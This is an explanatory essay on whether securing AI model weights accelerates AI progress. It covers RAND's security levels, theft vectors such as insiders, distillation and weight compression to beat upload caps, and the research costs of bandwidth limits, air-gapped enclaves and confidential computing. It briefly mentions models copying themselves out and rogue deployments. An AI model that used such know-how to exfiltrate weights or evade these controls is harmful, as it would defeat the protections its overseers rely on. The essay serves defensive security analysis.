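# Whether securing AI model weights speeds up AI development

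## Model weights, how they are secured, and what counts as a capability externality

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, has billions of them, and they determine what the model produces from a given input. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the model and alter it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading American developers, keep the weights of their best models private and sell access to those models over the internet. Weight security means the measures that stop people, or AI systems acting on their own, from copying the weights without permission, including measures to secure the data centres and networks that hold them.

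Many people who rank AI safety work by its side effects consider weight security unusually free of harmful ones. Some safety techniques also make models more capable, which may bring forward the dangers researchers hoped to reduce, but guarding a file does not seem to do this. Critics argue that security can bring those dangers forward indirectly, because a developer whose weights cannot be stolen has more to gain by getting ahead and may feel safe building larger systems. Defenders reply that security hinders research inside the lab and keeps dangerous capabilities from spreading. Much of this disagreement depends on what a thief would gain from the weights and what counts as a side effect.

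### What a thief gains, and what the thief still lacks

Training a frontier model (one that matches or exceeds the best of its time) takes a great deal of computing power, data and unpublished method, and produces the model's weights. RAND (2024), the American research organisation whose study of weight theft supplies most of the field's vocabulary, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (words or parts of words). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training costs and pays only to run the model.

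The thief also escapes the developer's controls. In Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), a podcast interview, Nevo, the lead author of the RAND study, explained that a developer can monitor its own interface for misuse and train a model to refuse dangerous requests. But it cannot monitor a copy running on someone else's machines, and further training can remove the refusals. The same is true of open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless".

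A thief who has the weights still needs some computing power, some skill in machine learning, and perhaps details of the model's architecture (its structure before training), which cannot always be worked out from the weights. Nevo called these remaining needs "fairly small potatoes". That seems right for somebody who wants to misuse a model, but less clearly right for a company or a state that wants to keep up with the leaders. Such a rival needs enough chips to serve many users, more chips to train a successor, and staff who can do the training. It also gets only one version of the model, while the victim goes on to develop the next. Nevo granted that this matters for competition between countries, though he thought a theft might still give the thief years of advantage. He thought it hardly mattered for misuse, since a model that can do something terrible can still do it after a better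 one exists.

The thief also lacks most of the developer's algorithmic secrets, the unpublished methods for training and running models that sit in code, documents and people's heads. Developers rely on these methods to keep improving their models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms halved the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. Weights reveal some of a developer's methods but not all, and the paper treats weights and methods as separate assets that a developer might reasonably protect to different degrees, since methods are harder to secure than a file. Stealing weights therefore gives the thief the model's current capability but much less of the ability to improve on it.

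### RAND's attackers and security levels

RAND built its framework from the literature and from interviews with 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at frontier AI companies. It first defined five classes of attacker by the resources behind an operation, from amateurs to the most capable states, with each class having all the abilities of the one below. It then listed 38 attack vectors, which are ways to reach the weights or get a step closer to them, and sorted these into nine categories. Some are ordinary hacking, such as exploiting a known flaw in outdated software. Others involve bribery, planted job candidates, tampered equipment from a supplier, or an armed break-in. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these vectors somewhere. A few are specific to AI. In distillation, for instance, an attacker copies some of a model's capability by training a new model on its outputs. This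 doesn't require access to the weights, so securing them doesn't prevent it.

Experts then scored each attack vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker. The score represents how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with only basic defences. RAND matched each class to a security level, from SL1 to SL5. A measure against a vector belongs to the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 on that vector, though the team adjusted the lists after further rounds with the experts. Eight of the 38 vectors are probably feasible only for the two strongest classes, so a company that worries only about criminals could ignore them.

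| Level | Attackers it should stop | A typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack at random | Multifactor authentication for staff accounts |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on local devices |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access to the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
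| SL4 | Standard operations of leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that caps the rate at which data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for all weights not in production use |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

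The restricted software at SL3 guards against insiders. Nevo illustrated the risk to Rodriguez and Harris by supposing that 50 employees can read the weights and that each is 98% certain not to leak them. If their choices are independent, the chance that nobody leaks is 0.98 to the power of 50, a little over one third. Having more trustworthy employees helps, but giving fewer of them access, or letting them work with a model without being able to copy it, helps much more. The cap on output at SL4 works because the weights are such a large file. Frontier weights run to terabytes, and at an illustrative rate of one megabyte per second, a single terabyte would take eleven and a half days to get out. The cap would not noticeably slow the theft of a training trick that fits on one page. The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and cheap, while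 others thought them both ineffective and harmful to legitimate work.

That disagreement is typical of the upper end of the scale. The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but differed widely on SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The levels are therefore structured expert judgement, not test results, and they don't show how much a given investment lowers the chance of theft. RAND judged SL5 out of reach in 2024 and expected that developers would need help from national security agencies to attain it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) is the first revision of a standard that sets out requirements for SL5.

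### Where developers stand now

Developers say little about their level of security, so outsiders have to estimate it. The newest estimate, in the 2026 essay *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts frontier AI companies at a level "broadly equivalent" to SL3. By that estimate, they can disrupt attacks by crime syndicates and insiders but not by states. The estimate covers the industry as a group, and individual companies may well differ.

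Earlier judgements were lower. In her May talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) guessed that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with perhaps a few starting on parts of SL4 and some much further behind. She presented this as her own estimate. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of around 40 people from across the industry who want American labs to have the option of SL5 within three years. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, which assesses companies individually, guesses that OpenAI is slightly above SL2 and accepts Google DeepMind's own claim to have reached SL2. It calls "very implausible" the claim by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, that its security would stop a motivated thief who does not work for a state.

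There are some reasons to treat SL3 as the generous end of the range. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (August 2026) lists 262 specific controls for reaching that level and countering 31 highly feasible attack vectors. A developer could put the controls in place within six to twelve months. The plan suggests that RAND saw work left to do, although a developer could already have carried it out. The leading companies have also had break-ins. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* reports that in July 2026 three researchers at Hacktron AI, a cybersecurity firm, got into the accounts of several OpenAI employees and from there into the company's main store of code. In late October another start-up, Cathedral Systems, said that it had reached internal Anthropic discussions of sensitive model details.

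Neither incident is a known theft of weights. OpenAI told reporters that the code repository does not contain weights. If that is right, the intruders got closer to algorithmic secrets than to the weights, and a company could have SL3 protection around its weights and still suffer both incidents.

### Direct spillover and indirect effects

A capability externality is an advance in a model's general capabilities that safety work causes as a side effect. The idea comes from *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022). General capabilities include accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning and decision-making. A researcher who improves a model on some measure of safety may leave these capabilities unchanged, or may improve them too, which would be an externality.

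Hendrycks and Mazeika use truthfulness as an example. Making a model more accurate makes it more truthful, but also more capable in general. Improving its honesty or its calibration (how well its stated confidence matches how often it is right) also makes it more truthful, and adds much less to its capabilities. They think greater capability has mixed effects on safety and isn't bad in itself. They therefore recommend that researchers measure changes in both a safety score and a standard capability test, and prefer work that improves safety without raising capability. Their paper also includes a checklist for judging a project's effects on existential risk, which other people have since applied to security.

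Weight security looks close to harmless by this definition, because guarding a data centre or capping a network link doesn't change the model's score on a reasoning test. But the test compares one model before and after a change, so it doesn't measure whether feeling secure led a developer to go ahead with a training run it would otherwise have put off. Hendrycks and Mazeika mention a similar worry, that safety work could create a false sense of safety and lead companies to deploy models earlier. They answer that many companies at the time clearly lacked any credible safety effort, and that the field should be on guard in future.

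Direct spillover is a capability externality in which safety researchers learn or build something that others use to make stronger models. An indirect effect changes how fast capabilities advance by altering incentives, permissions or costs, without transferring useful knowledge. The common view of weight security concerns direct spillover, while most of the objections to it concern indirect effects. Both the view and the objections could be correct, and evidence that settles one may not bear on the other.

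Hendrycks and Mazeika give a reason to count indirect effects, even if they are speculative. They criticise the demand that safety research show a direct causal link to a particular failure, because accidents in complex systems often have remote and diffuse causes, such as competitive pressure and a field's incentives. If we credit safety work with indirect benefits of that kind, we should also count its indirect harms.

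Nor do indirect effects all push towards faster progress. Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, warn that overly strict security rules could limit innovation, put up barriers to small firms and harm American competitiveness. Those are all ways of slowing somebody down. The effects to weigh are these:

- Security work may produce shared knowledge, such as tools or findings that help other people to train stronger models.
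- Restricted access, reviews and isolated networks may slow research inside the lab that adopts them.
- If rivals cannot copy the winner's model, winning is a larger prize, and developers may race for it by spending more or taking more risk to get there first.
- A developer that has promised to reach a stated level of security before it trains or releases a model gains permission to scale up once it gets there.
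- Rivals who cannot steal a capability have to develop it themselves or do without, which slows its diffusion, that is, its spread from the developer that first had it.

Only shared knowledge is direct spillover. Slower diffusion is part of the purpose of weight security. It is not a capability externality, because an externality is an advance and slower diffusion means that some developers advance less. The list includes it because it has to be weighed against any externality the other effects produce. For example, if security moved the leader forward by a month but held back a dozen rivals by a year, it would be hard to condemn it for speeding up the leader.

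Whether each effect speeds up or slows down AI development also depends on whose progress one measures. A theft advances the thief but does not at first change the frontier, the most advanced capability in existence, which the victim already had. Preventing the theft therefore slows the rival and leaves the frontier where it was, unless the thief would have built something better from the stolen copy or the victim would have reacted to the loss. A larger prize may spur on a rival that is close behind and discourage one that is far back. Security measures that slow a lab's research hold back that lab, but if an equally strong competitor does not adopt them, the frontier moves at the competitor's pace.

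## Why experts rate security work as adding almost nothing to capabilities

Experts who believe that securing model weights adds almost nothing to AI capabilities are relying on judgement and have not measured the effect. Even a sceptic, in *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, grants that there is a "consensus view" in favour of stronger security at leading AI labs. But the experts who favour this work have rarely asked whether it speeds up AI. Most have judged related questions, such as how important or neglected security is, or whether a similar kind of research helps people build stronger models.

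### A one-line verdict on a neighbouring field

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), which Hendrycks co-wrote, gives the clearest statement of the near-zero view ("x-risk" is short for existential risk). For each research area it lists, the paper assesses how far progress would also advance general capabilities. Its verdict on machine learning for cyberdefence is a single sentence: "Much of the work in this space is engineering and not influencing upstream models." Upstream models are the general-purpose models that other people adapt to particular uses. The paper offers no measurements to support this verdict.

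Machine learning for cyberdefence is also a different activity from securing weights. It means training models to spot malware or intruders, and Hendrycks restricts it to clearly defensive tools, which rules out software that breaks into systems automatically, even to test them. Protecting AI models is one of the motives he gives, since ordinary software flaws could let powerful models spread, but his verdict covers only the detectors. It still seems reasonable to extend it to securing weights, because managing encryption keys involves no training and so is less likely to lead to a better way to train models in general, as work on a malware detector might.

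The verdict probably holds up better today for weight security than for the wider field it describes. Hendrycks expected better general models to help defenders by analysing longer and more complicated code, and this has since happened. *AI security*, a 2026 guide from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that the Firefox browser team fixed more security bugs in its first month with Anthropic's Mythos model than in the whole previous year. Securing a model's finished weights does not make it more capable, but training a general model to find flaws in code is likely to make it better at programming too, which would be a capability externality.

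Another reason not to rely too heavily on the verdict is that Hendrycks chose problems for the list partly because researchers could work on them without advancing capabilities. A low externality was therefore close to a requirement for inclusion. The entries still differ somewhat. In the entry on using machine learning to improve political leaders' forecasts and decisions, he makes almost the same remark about engineering, but adds that people should discourage the work if it starts to feed into general capabilities, a warning he does not give in the cyberdefence entry.

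Hendrycks gives cyberdefence two points out of three for importance and full marks for neglectedness and tractability. It loses a point because reckless actors may be able to develop powerful systems themselves, whether or not they can steal them. The entry also includes several criticisms, which he does not necessarily endorse:

- Funders should explore the area before they make large commitments.
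- They would also have to discourage research that makes attacks more powerful, or the area could do harm.
- The case for security is "just realpolitik", because it assumes that a system is much less likely to be safe in the wrong hands.
- Particular AI models may need protection, but better security in general isn't useful.

The last of these accepts the case for weight security but rejects the wider field. None of them is that security would speed up AI development.

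### Putting a limit on outgoing data through the checklist

Hendrycks and Mazeika's checklist, which they call an x-risk sheet, allows a more careful test. They intend it for researchers assessing their own papers. Six of its 15 questions (9 to 14) concern the balance between safety and capabilities, and question 8 concerns competitive pressure.

This table lists the answers to the sheet's questions for the SL4 hardware cap on how fast data can leave the weight store, as an example.

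| Question | Answer for the cap | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Does it trade off strongly against intelligence, other general capabilities or economic value? | No for intelligence, disputed for economic value | The model stays the same, but some of RAND's experts thought caps harm legitimate work |
| 9. How does it improve safety more than capabilities? | It makes theft slower | Nobody retrains or alters the model |
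| 10. How might it hasten general capabilities or existential risks? | No obvious way through shared knowledge | Other routes depend on how people react to the cap |
| 11. Does it advance tasks that capabilities researchers usually work on? | No | Restricting a network link is not such a task |
| 12. Does it help research towards general goals, such as reasoning, planning, efficiency or data compression? | No, with a possible exception for compression | Engineers might shrink models to move them under the cap |
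| 13. Does general cognitive ability strongly predict the capability in question? | Does not apply | The cap gives the model no new capability |
| 14. Does the safety come from advancing other capabilities or the study of AI? | No | The cap would protect any very large file |

Compression is a possible but minor exception. A cap on bandwidth between sites would give engineers who move models a reason to compress them better, and smaller models are cheaper to run. But developers already have strong commercial reasons to cut running costs, so the cap would add little.

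By this test, the bandwidth cap seems to add less to capabilities than some of the safety research that Hendrycks and Mazeika assess in their own examples, because it has no comparable by-product that others could use. One project built text-based games for testing whether AI agents behave morally. To run the experiments in reasonable time, the researchers modified a widely used software library to generate text from GPT-2, an early language model, more efficiently. Hendrycks and Mazeika acknowledge in the filled-in sheet that this contributes to capabilities research, though only slightly, because other tools already gave similar speedups. Another example, adversarial training, trains a model on deliberately misleading inputs. It lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs and raises training costs, but other researchers found that related methods improved the overall performance of language models.

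Hendrycks and Mazeika treat a "yes" to Question 8 as a bad sign, because developers under competitive pressure tend to drop burdensome safety measures unless regulation requires them. But on the narrower question of whether security speeds up AI, a "yes" here, unlike on the other questions, is evidence that it doesn't, because a cap that gets in the way of legitimate work slows the lab that adopts it.

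Blank boxes are also weaker evidence than they seem. Hendrycks and Mazeika tell researchers to leave a box blank if the question does not apply, so a blank can mean either that the work avoids a harm or that the question is irrelevant to it. Question 13 is blank for the cap because there is no model capability to assess. Questions 11 and 14 arguably barely apply either, since they suit a paper about training models better than a piece of network hardware.

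The larger gap is that the sheet lacks specific questions about indirect effects, such as whether the cap would encourage racing, give a developer permission to scale up, slow the lab's own research or hold back rivals. Question 10 could cover racing and permission to scale up, but only if the person filling in the sheet thinks of them. Hendrycks and Mazeika do consider a political side effect in one of their own answers, where they say that software that detects unusual behaviour could help to entrench totalitarian regimes. Their answers for the moral games and adversarial training are about tools and techniques.

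The sheet gives more guidance on indirect benefits. Question 3 asks researchers to describe how their work reduces risk in diffuse ways, with incentive structures and competition pressures as examples. A security researcher could therefore credit the cap with easing competition between labs, and nothing later in the sheet specifically prompts them to consider whether it might make that competition worse.

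### What funders, career advisers and practitioners argue

In *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, Abbey Chaver of the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) set out which security problems matter most for catastrophic risk, how many people work on them, and which skills are scarce. She calls the investigation "relatively shallow" and says the conclusions are her own, not an official position of the funder.

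Her shortlist has five problems, and weight security is only part of it:

- keeping model weights and algorithms from theft and tampering;
- controlling who may use a model, so as to prevent misuse;
- verifying what computing power is being used for;
- working safely with AI systems that nobody fully trusts;
- preventing, detecting and responding to rogue deployments, in which an AI system runs outside its developer's control.

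Chaver estimates that about 120 people have significantly advanced these areas with existential risk in mind, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 working full time. She listed organisations and guessed how many people at each had contributed, and she thinks she probably missed independent or unpublished work. By the same method, she counts 150 to 200 people working to secure critical infrastructure such as power and water systems, a field she considers important but relatively well resourced.

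She puts security on the shortlist mostly because so few people work on it. She adds that security problems are well defined, that many techniques already exist, and that the work would still be useful if AI developers moved to a different kind of system. She thinks security matters most if AI becomes dangerously capable before anyone knows how to align it (make it reliably pursue the goals its developers intend).

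Chaver also lists arguments against security work. A superintelligent AI might evade any protection, security may prove intractable, and other fields may be smaller and at least as important. More security may also increase other risks, "like concentration of power or a preemptive strike". She doesn't explain how security might lead to a preemptive strike, but presumably a state that can neither steal nor match a rival's AI might attack the rival before falling too far behind. She calls the objections reasonable and her list probably incomplete, and she doesn't estimate the size of either risk.

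She does not list faster AI progress. But a preemptive strike makes sense only if a secure lead in AI is very valuable, and a lead that valuable is also worth racing for. Her admission therefore grants one premise of the racing objection.

80,000 Hours calls its review an in-depth investigation, but the drawbacks it lists are even less relevant to whether security work speeds up AI development. AI changes so fast that security work may not stay useful for long, colleagues may lack security experience, and people in such a young field have to find their own direction. These are mostly drawbacks for the person taking the job. The effect of the work on the pace of AI is largely outside the scope of a career guide, so its omission is weak evidence.

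The guide does contain an argument that security could slow AI development. If governments cannot secure and verify AI systems, they cannot tell whether others are keeping to a treaty or a pause, and the United States and China may keep racing because neither trusts the other to stop. This is a good argument for verification but less clearly one for protecting weights, since a country could guard its models well and still let nobody check what it was training. 80,000 Hours itself warns that even secure, aligned AI could become the focus of an arms race.

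In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future* (2022), Ladish and Heim argue that better security at organisations developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), and at their suppliers, could reduce existential risk. By AGI they mean AI that matches people across most kinds of thinking. Better security could reduce the risk by lowering the competitive pressure on those organisations and by making it harder for incautious or uncooperative actors to develop AGI. At the time, Ladish worked on Anthropic's security team and Heim at GovAI, a research centre for AI governance, but both were giving their own views.

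Most of Ladish and Heim's evidence supports the claim about incautious actors. States have military and commercial reasons to steal AI technology, and may come to see AGI as strategically vital whether or not they are right. The systems are also hard to defend. The paper that introduced GPT-3 had 31 authors, each of whom would have had a laptop and some access to the models, and the Linux kernel, a small part of the underlying software, has over 20 million lines of code. Ladish and Heim point out that even the Manhattan Project failed to keep its secrets. They also cite a break-in at the chip designer Nvidia, possibly by teenagers, and suggest that stolen designs could help less cautious competitors make stronger AI chips. If so, security at suppliers also slows diffusion.

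Ladish and Heim's essay supports the claim that theft is a serious threat much better than the claim that preventing it would ease competitive pressure. One possible argument for the second claim is that a leader that expects a rival to copy its model has only a short lead, and so has little time to spend on caution. But a rival that can't copy the model may try harder to build its own. Ladish and Heim do not weigh these reactions against each other.

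### A survey of 53 experts

*Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) collected ratings more systematically. It invited 515 researchers to rate 105 technical areas of AI reliability and security, and 53 took part, about half of them academics. Each rated only the areas they knew, on a scale from 1 to 5.

The experts rated how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The importance statement was that solving the area's core problems and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in economic damage. The tractability statement was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average ratings to get a "promise" score, and ranked the 76 areas that had at least three ratings on both statements. The results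 for the areas closest to weight security are below.

| Area | Importance | Tractability | Rank out of 76 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential computing (hardware that shields a model while it runs) | 4.57 | 3.43 | 23 |
| Weight security and key management | 4.50 | 3.25 | 31 |
| Datacentre security | 4.14 | 3.43 | 34 |
| Supply chain integrity | 4.57 | 3.00 | 41 |
| Access control and interface hardening | 4.75 | 2.75 | 44 |
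| Preventing models from copying themselves out | 4.00 | 2.75 | 58 |
| Preventing extraction of a model through its answers | 3.00 | 2.67 | 73 |

Most of these areas scored high on importance but lower on tractability. O'Brien and colleagues conclude that security engineering probably needs larger programmes lasting several years. Hendrycks gave cyberdefence roughly the opposite ratings, with high tractability and lower importance. The two assessments do not really conflict, because training a malware detector is a much smaller job than securing a frontier lab against a state.

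The numbers are fragile, though. Only four people rated weight security, so a one-point change in one person's rating would have shifted the average by a quarter of a point. Seven rated datacentre security, and their disagreement was the third largest for any area in the survey. O'Brien and colleagues say readers should treat the results as directional.

The survey did not ask experts about capability externalities. The importance question might cover them indirectly, because someone who thought weight security would greatly speed up dangerous AI should hesitate to agree that it reduces severe harm. The high scores do suggest that these few raters did not expect side effects to cancel the benefits. But the wording did not prompt them to consider side effects, and O'Brien and colleagues deliberately left governance and social factors out of the survey. The list did include methods for preventing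 the concentration of power in AI, but too few people rated that area for it to be ranked.

Some respondents may have thought about externalities anyway. One worried that the top-ranked area, research on predicting which capabilities emerge as models grow, could lead to dual-use advances that offset its safety benefits. O'Brien and colleagues discuss comments on only four areas, none of them about protecting weights, so we can't tell whether anyone had a similar worry about security.

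Other panels have come closer to the subject of security at labs. RAND's interviewees rated attacks and defences. O'Brien and colleagues also mention a 2023 survey by the Centre for the Governance of AI, which gathered expert views on which governance practices labs should adopt. Neither asked whether securing model weights would make AI advance faster, and there appears to be no published survey of experts that did.

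### How much the agreement is worth

Expert agreement is fairly good evidence about direct spillover. An engineer can look at a bandwidth cap or a key-management system and see whether anything in it would help someone train a stronger model. Usually nothing would, and only a surprising discovery would change that. The lack of measurement matters little here because the mechanism is simple and the experts understand it.

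The experts' ratings are much weaker evidence about indirect effects. Knowing how to secure a server or train a model gives no special insight into whether a rival government will spend more once theft becomes harder, or whether a chief executive will approve a larger training run once the security team reports success. Chaver and Hendrycks did look for objections, so the absence of acceleration from their lists is some evidence against it. They may have considered the effect and thought it small, or it may not have occurred to them.

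These judgements are also not independent. 80,000 Hours thanks Chaver in its acknowledgements. Ladish and Heim wrote their essay as a follow-up to a 2019 post co-written by Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and they thank him for feedback. Chaver now works at the same organisation, which has since been renamed. These experts could all be right, but people who read and advise each other can share a blind spot. Several of them were also recruiting for the field when they wrote. Their agreement should therefore count for less than if they had reached it separately.

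Someone choosing between research projects can reasonably assume that work on securing weights has almost no direct effect on AI capabilities. That estimate doesn't cover the total effect on the pace of AI, which also depends on how labs, rivals and governments respond. More ratings of the same kind would do little to establish the total effect, since the raters would still be guessing at those responses.

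## What security measures do to the speed of AI research

Guesses about how rivals and governments will respond to better security are hard to check, but its effects inside a lab are easier to study. A security measure can change what researchers may do with a model, how long they wait for permission, or how fast the hardware runs, and engineers have measured some of these effects.

Two published designs show how much security measures vary in strictness. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes more than 100 controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. (ASL-3 is a tier on Anthropic's scale, not RAND's.) The March 2026 draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is much stricter. It puts development work on an isolated network and confines the weights of the most dangerous models to "weight enclaves", small zones within that network with tighter rules. Security staff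 at Anthropic and OpenAI were consulted on the draft, and one aim was to let labs keep innovating quickly, so there was reason to leave out restrictions that seemed unnecessary.

### Access, approvals and vetted code

The simplest measure is to limit direct access to the weights to fewer people and have everyone else use an interface that makes the weights hard to copy, as at RAND's SL3. People who need only the model's answers lose little, but those who want to alter the model or inspect its internal computations can do only what the interface allows, or have to ask a colleague with fuller access.

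Security measures slow research more when a lab restricts ideas as well as files. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, notes that fewer people then look at each research problem, which may slow progress. Thiergart thinks that dividing up information as strictly as American government programmes do would reduce AI labs' productivity too much to be practical. Both know the industry well, but they are offering judgements rather than measurements.

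Two-person approval requires a second person for any sensitive operation, such as moving the weights. Anthropic requires it for access to weights. Under the SL5 draft, software would enforce the rule, for example by splitting a cryptographic key between two people. One of them would need the highest of five staff clearances. Two people with that clearance would also have to be present in a secure area at all times and escort everyone else.

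Security measures slow researchers mostly by making them wait. If an experiment takes four hours and approval takes another two, a researcher who has to see each result before planning the next experiment completes a third fewer experiments, while one who runs several at once loses much less. The person approving an experiment may sometimes catch an expensive mistake, but the procedure doesn't teach anyone how to train a better model.

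Allowing only vetted software is a bigger change to how researchers work. The lab keeps a list of approved programs and blocks everything else, as Anthropic does on its staff's computers. In an SL5 enclave, all code has to pass tests and carry a cryptographic signature before it runs, and the draft bans interactive coding there. AI researchers often type a few lines, look at the result and adjust, so this would slow exploratory work considerably.

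The draft limits the slowdown by applying looser rules outside the enclaves. There, researchers and AI models can run code that no human has fully reviewed, on confined machines with few privileges. Less dangerous models also stay outside, so a team can develop a method on a weaker model and take only the finished code into the enclave. This doesn't help much if the team is studying something that only the strongest model does.

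Strict vetting also means inspecting or replacing a great deal of outside software, some of it maintained by volunteers. Building replacements in-house takes engineers away from other work, and the replacements may be less secure at first because fewer people have used them and found their flaws.

### Limits on outgoing data

Anthropic has also introduced preliminary limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that such limits work no matter how the attacker got in.

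The weights of a model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, take up one terabyte (TB), or eight trillion bits. A connection of 100 megabits per second (Mbit/s) can transfer them in about 22 hours. At 1 Mbit/s, the transfer takes about 93 days, which gives defenders far longer to notice a theft. The table compares the weights with two things researchers might want to export, assuming four bytes of text per token and a model with 100 layers that each produce 10,000 two-byte numbers per token.

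| Data leaving the enclave | Size | At 100 Mbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of a one-trillion-parameter model | 1 TB | 22 hours | 93 days |
| One million tokens of text answers | 4 MB | 0.3 seconds | 32 seconds |
| The model's internal calculations for those tokens | 2 TB | 44 hours | 185 days |

The cap doesn't slow training inside one data centre, since the traffic between chips never crosses the boundary. It barely affects experiments that export only text. But it rules out sending large records of a model's internal calculations to another site, which some interpretability research (the study of how models work inside) would otherwise involve. The SL5 draft moves this research into the enclave so only the findings have to leave, but the ban on interactive coding then applies to it.

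Serving the public is harder still. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) got about 6,000 tokens per second from a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips. On the assumption above, a 1 Mbit/s connection would carry the plain text from only about five such servers. That may be enough for a research group, but not for a popular product.

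The SL5 draft suggests ways to save bandwidth. A lab could export a model's answer without its working, or have the strongest model write a short experiment plan for weaker models outside the enclave to carry out. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests that defenders could also compress the answers and tighten the cap, because text compresses better than weights usually do. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) counts upload limits among the most straightforward and effective defences, but a thief who could compress the weights to a quarter of their size would cut the 93 days to 23. A lab has to allow for this when it sets its cap, and the SL5 draft does not specify a figure.

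Training across several sites is a major exception to the claim that the cap does not affect training. Under the draft, each enclave must sit in a single facility, and any transfer above the cap must travel on encrypted physical media. Computers that train one large model together normally exchange updates about as large as the model itself, and they do so repeatedly. According to the draft, training across sites may prove infeasible under this rule, and physically delivering updates once a day is a speculative alternative. If a lab needed several sites for its largest training run, this rule could slow the run more than all the approvals and code reviews.

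### Isolated networks

Researchers on an air-gapped network, which has no connection to outside networks, can't download a software library or consult a website when they need to. Under the SL5 draft, everything from outside first goes to a staging area, where automated tools check it for content meant to corrupt or manipulate an AI model. People then review what the tools flag. The rule covers training data, tests, prompts, code and configuration files. The draft also bans wireless devices, cameras, microphones and video calls in the secure rooms.

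The draft lets a lab use encrypted links to connect offices in different cities to the isolated network, provided that every office meets the same physical standard. The lab therefore doesn't have to persuade engineers to move to remote data centres, which Thiergart thought would be very hard.

Isolation would have a more obvious commercial cost, because a lab couldn't sell online access to a model that runs only on an isolated network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* considers a lab close to automating its own AI research, for which internal use would be worth more than sales. The lab would lose revenue but could give its own researchers the chips that had been serving customers, so its research might even speed up for a while, despite the inconvenience.

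Screening incoming data has a small chance of helping labs train better models. The draft requires labs to invest in research on detecting malicious content, since nobody yet has a reliable method. A tool that finds deliberately poisoned examples might also find low-quality ones, and removing those can improve training. But the draft doesn't ask for general data cleaning, which developers already have strong reasons to work on.

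### What encryption costs on current chips

Confidential computing protects data while it is in use, as ordinary encryption already does for data in storage and in transit. The processor and the AI chips keep a protected area that the machine's operator can't read, and they encrypt whatever passes between them. Before sending the weights, their owner can check a signed report from the hardware of the software it has loaded. This lets a developer run a model on someone else's machine without showing the weights to the operator.

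Asad and Grunseid measured how much protection slows serving and training on one machine with an Intel processor and eight B200 chips. They ran each workload with protection on and off, keeping the disks, model and chips the same. The figures below are losses in output per second for serving and increases in time per step for training.

| Workload | B200 chips | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
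| Serving Qwen3-8B with standard software | 1 | 34–39% |
| Serving Qwen2.5-72B with modified software, most request sizes | 1 | About 1% or less |
| Serving MiniMax-M2.7, a 229-billion-parameter model | 4 | 1.5% |
| Serving the same model | 8 | About 3% |
| Training a 43-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model | 8 | 11% |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model with 16-bit numbers | 8 | 13% |
| Training the same model with 8-bit numbers | 8 | 24% |

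The large loss in the first row occurs mainly because the chip has to wait for each token's encrypted transfer to finish before working on the next. Without protection, the processor collects each token while the chip works on the next one. When Asad and Grunseid moved the transfer to a separate software worker, nearly all the loss disappeared.

Protection also increases the time each command to the chip takes, from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. In a test program that sent 181 commands per step, this made each step take 2.4 times as long. Bundling the commands so that the processor could send them together reduced the slowdown to 4%.

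Software can't remove the slowdown from encrypting traffic between chips. Encryption slowed direct transfers by roughly 11 to 18%. Training a model needs more of this traffic than serving it does, so encryption slows training more. If a three-month training run slowed by 10 to 13%, it would take another nine to twelve days.

An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025), reported far larger slowdowns. Protection made training on four chips 8.7 times slower on average, and 41.6 times slower for GPT-2-XL, an old language model. Each chip trained its own copy of the model, and the chips had to synchronize their updates after every step. For GPT-2-XL, this took 142 exchanges per step, so four chips needed 1,704 encryption and authentication operations. The researchers cut the slowdown to about three times by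 sending the updates in fewer, larger batches.

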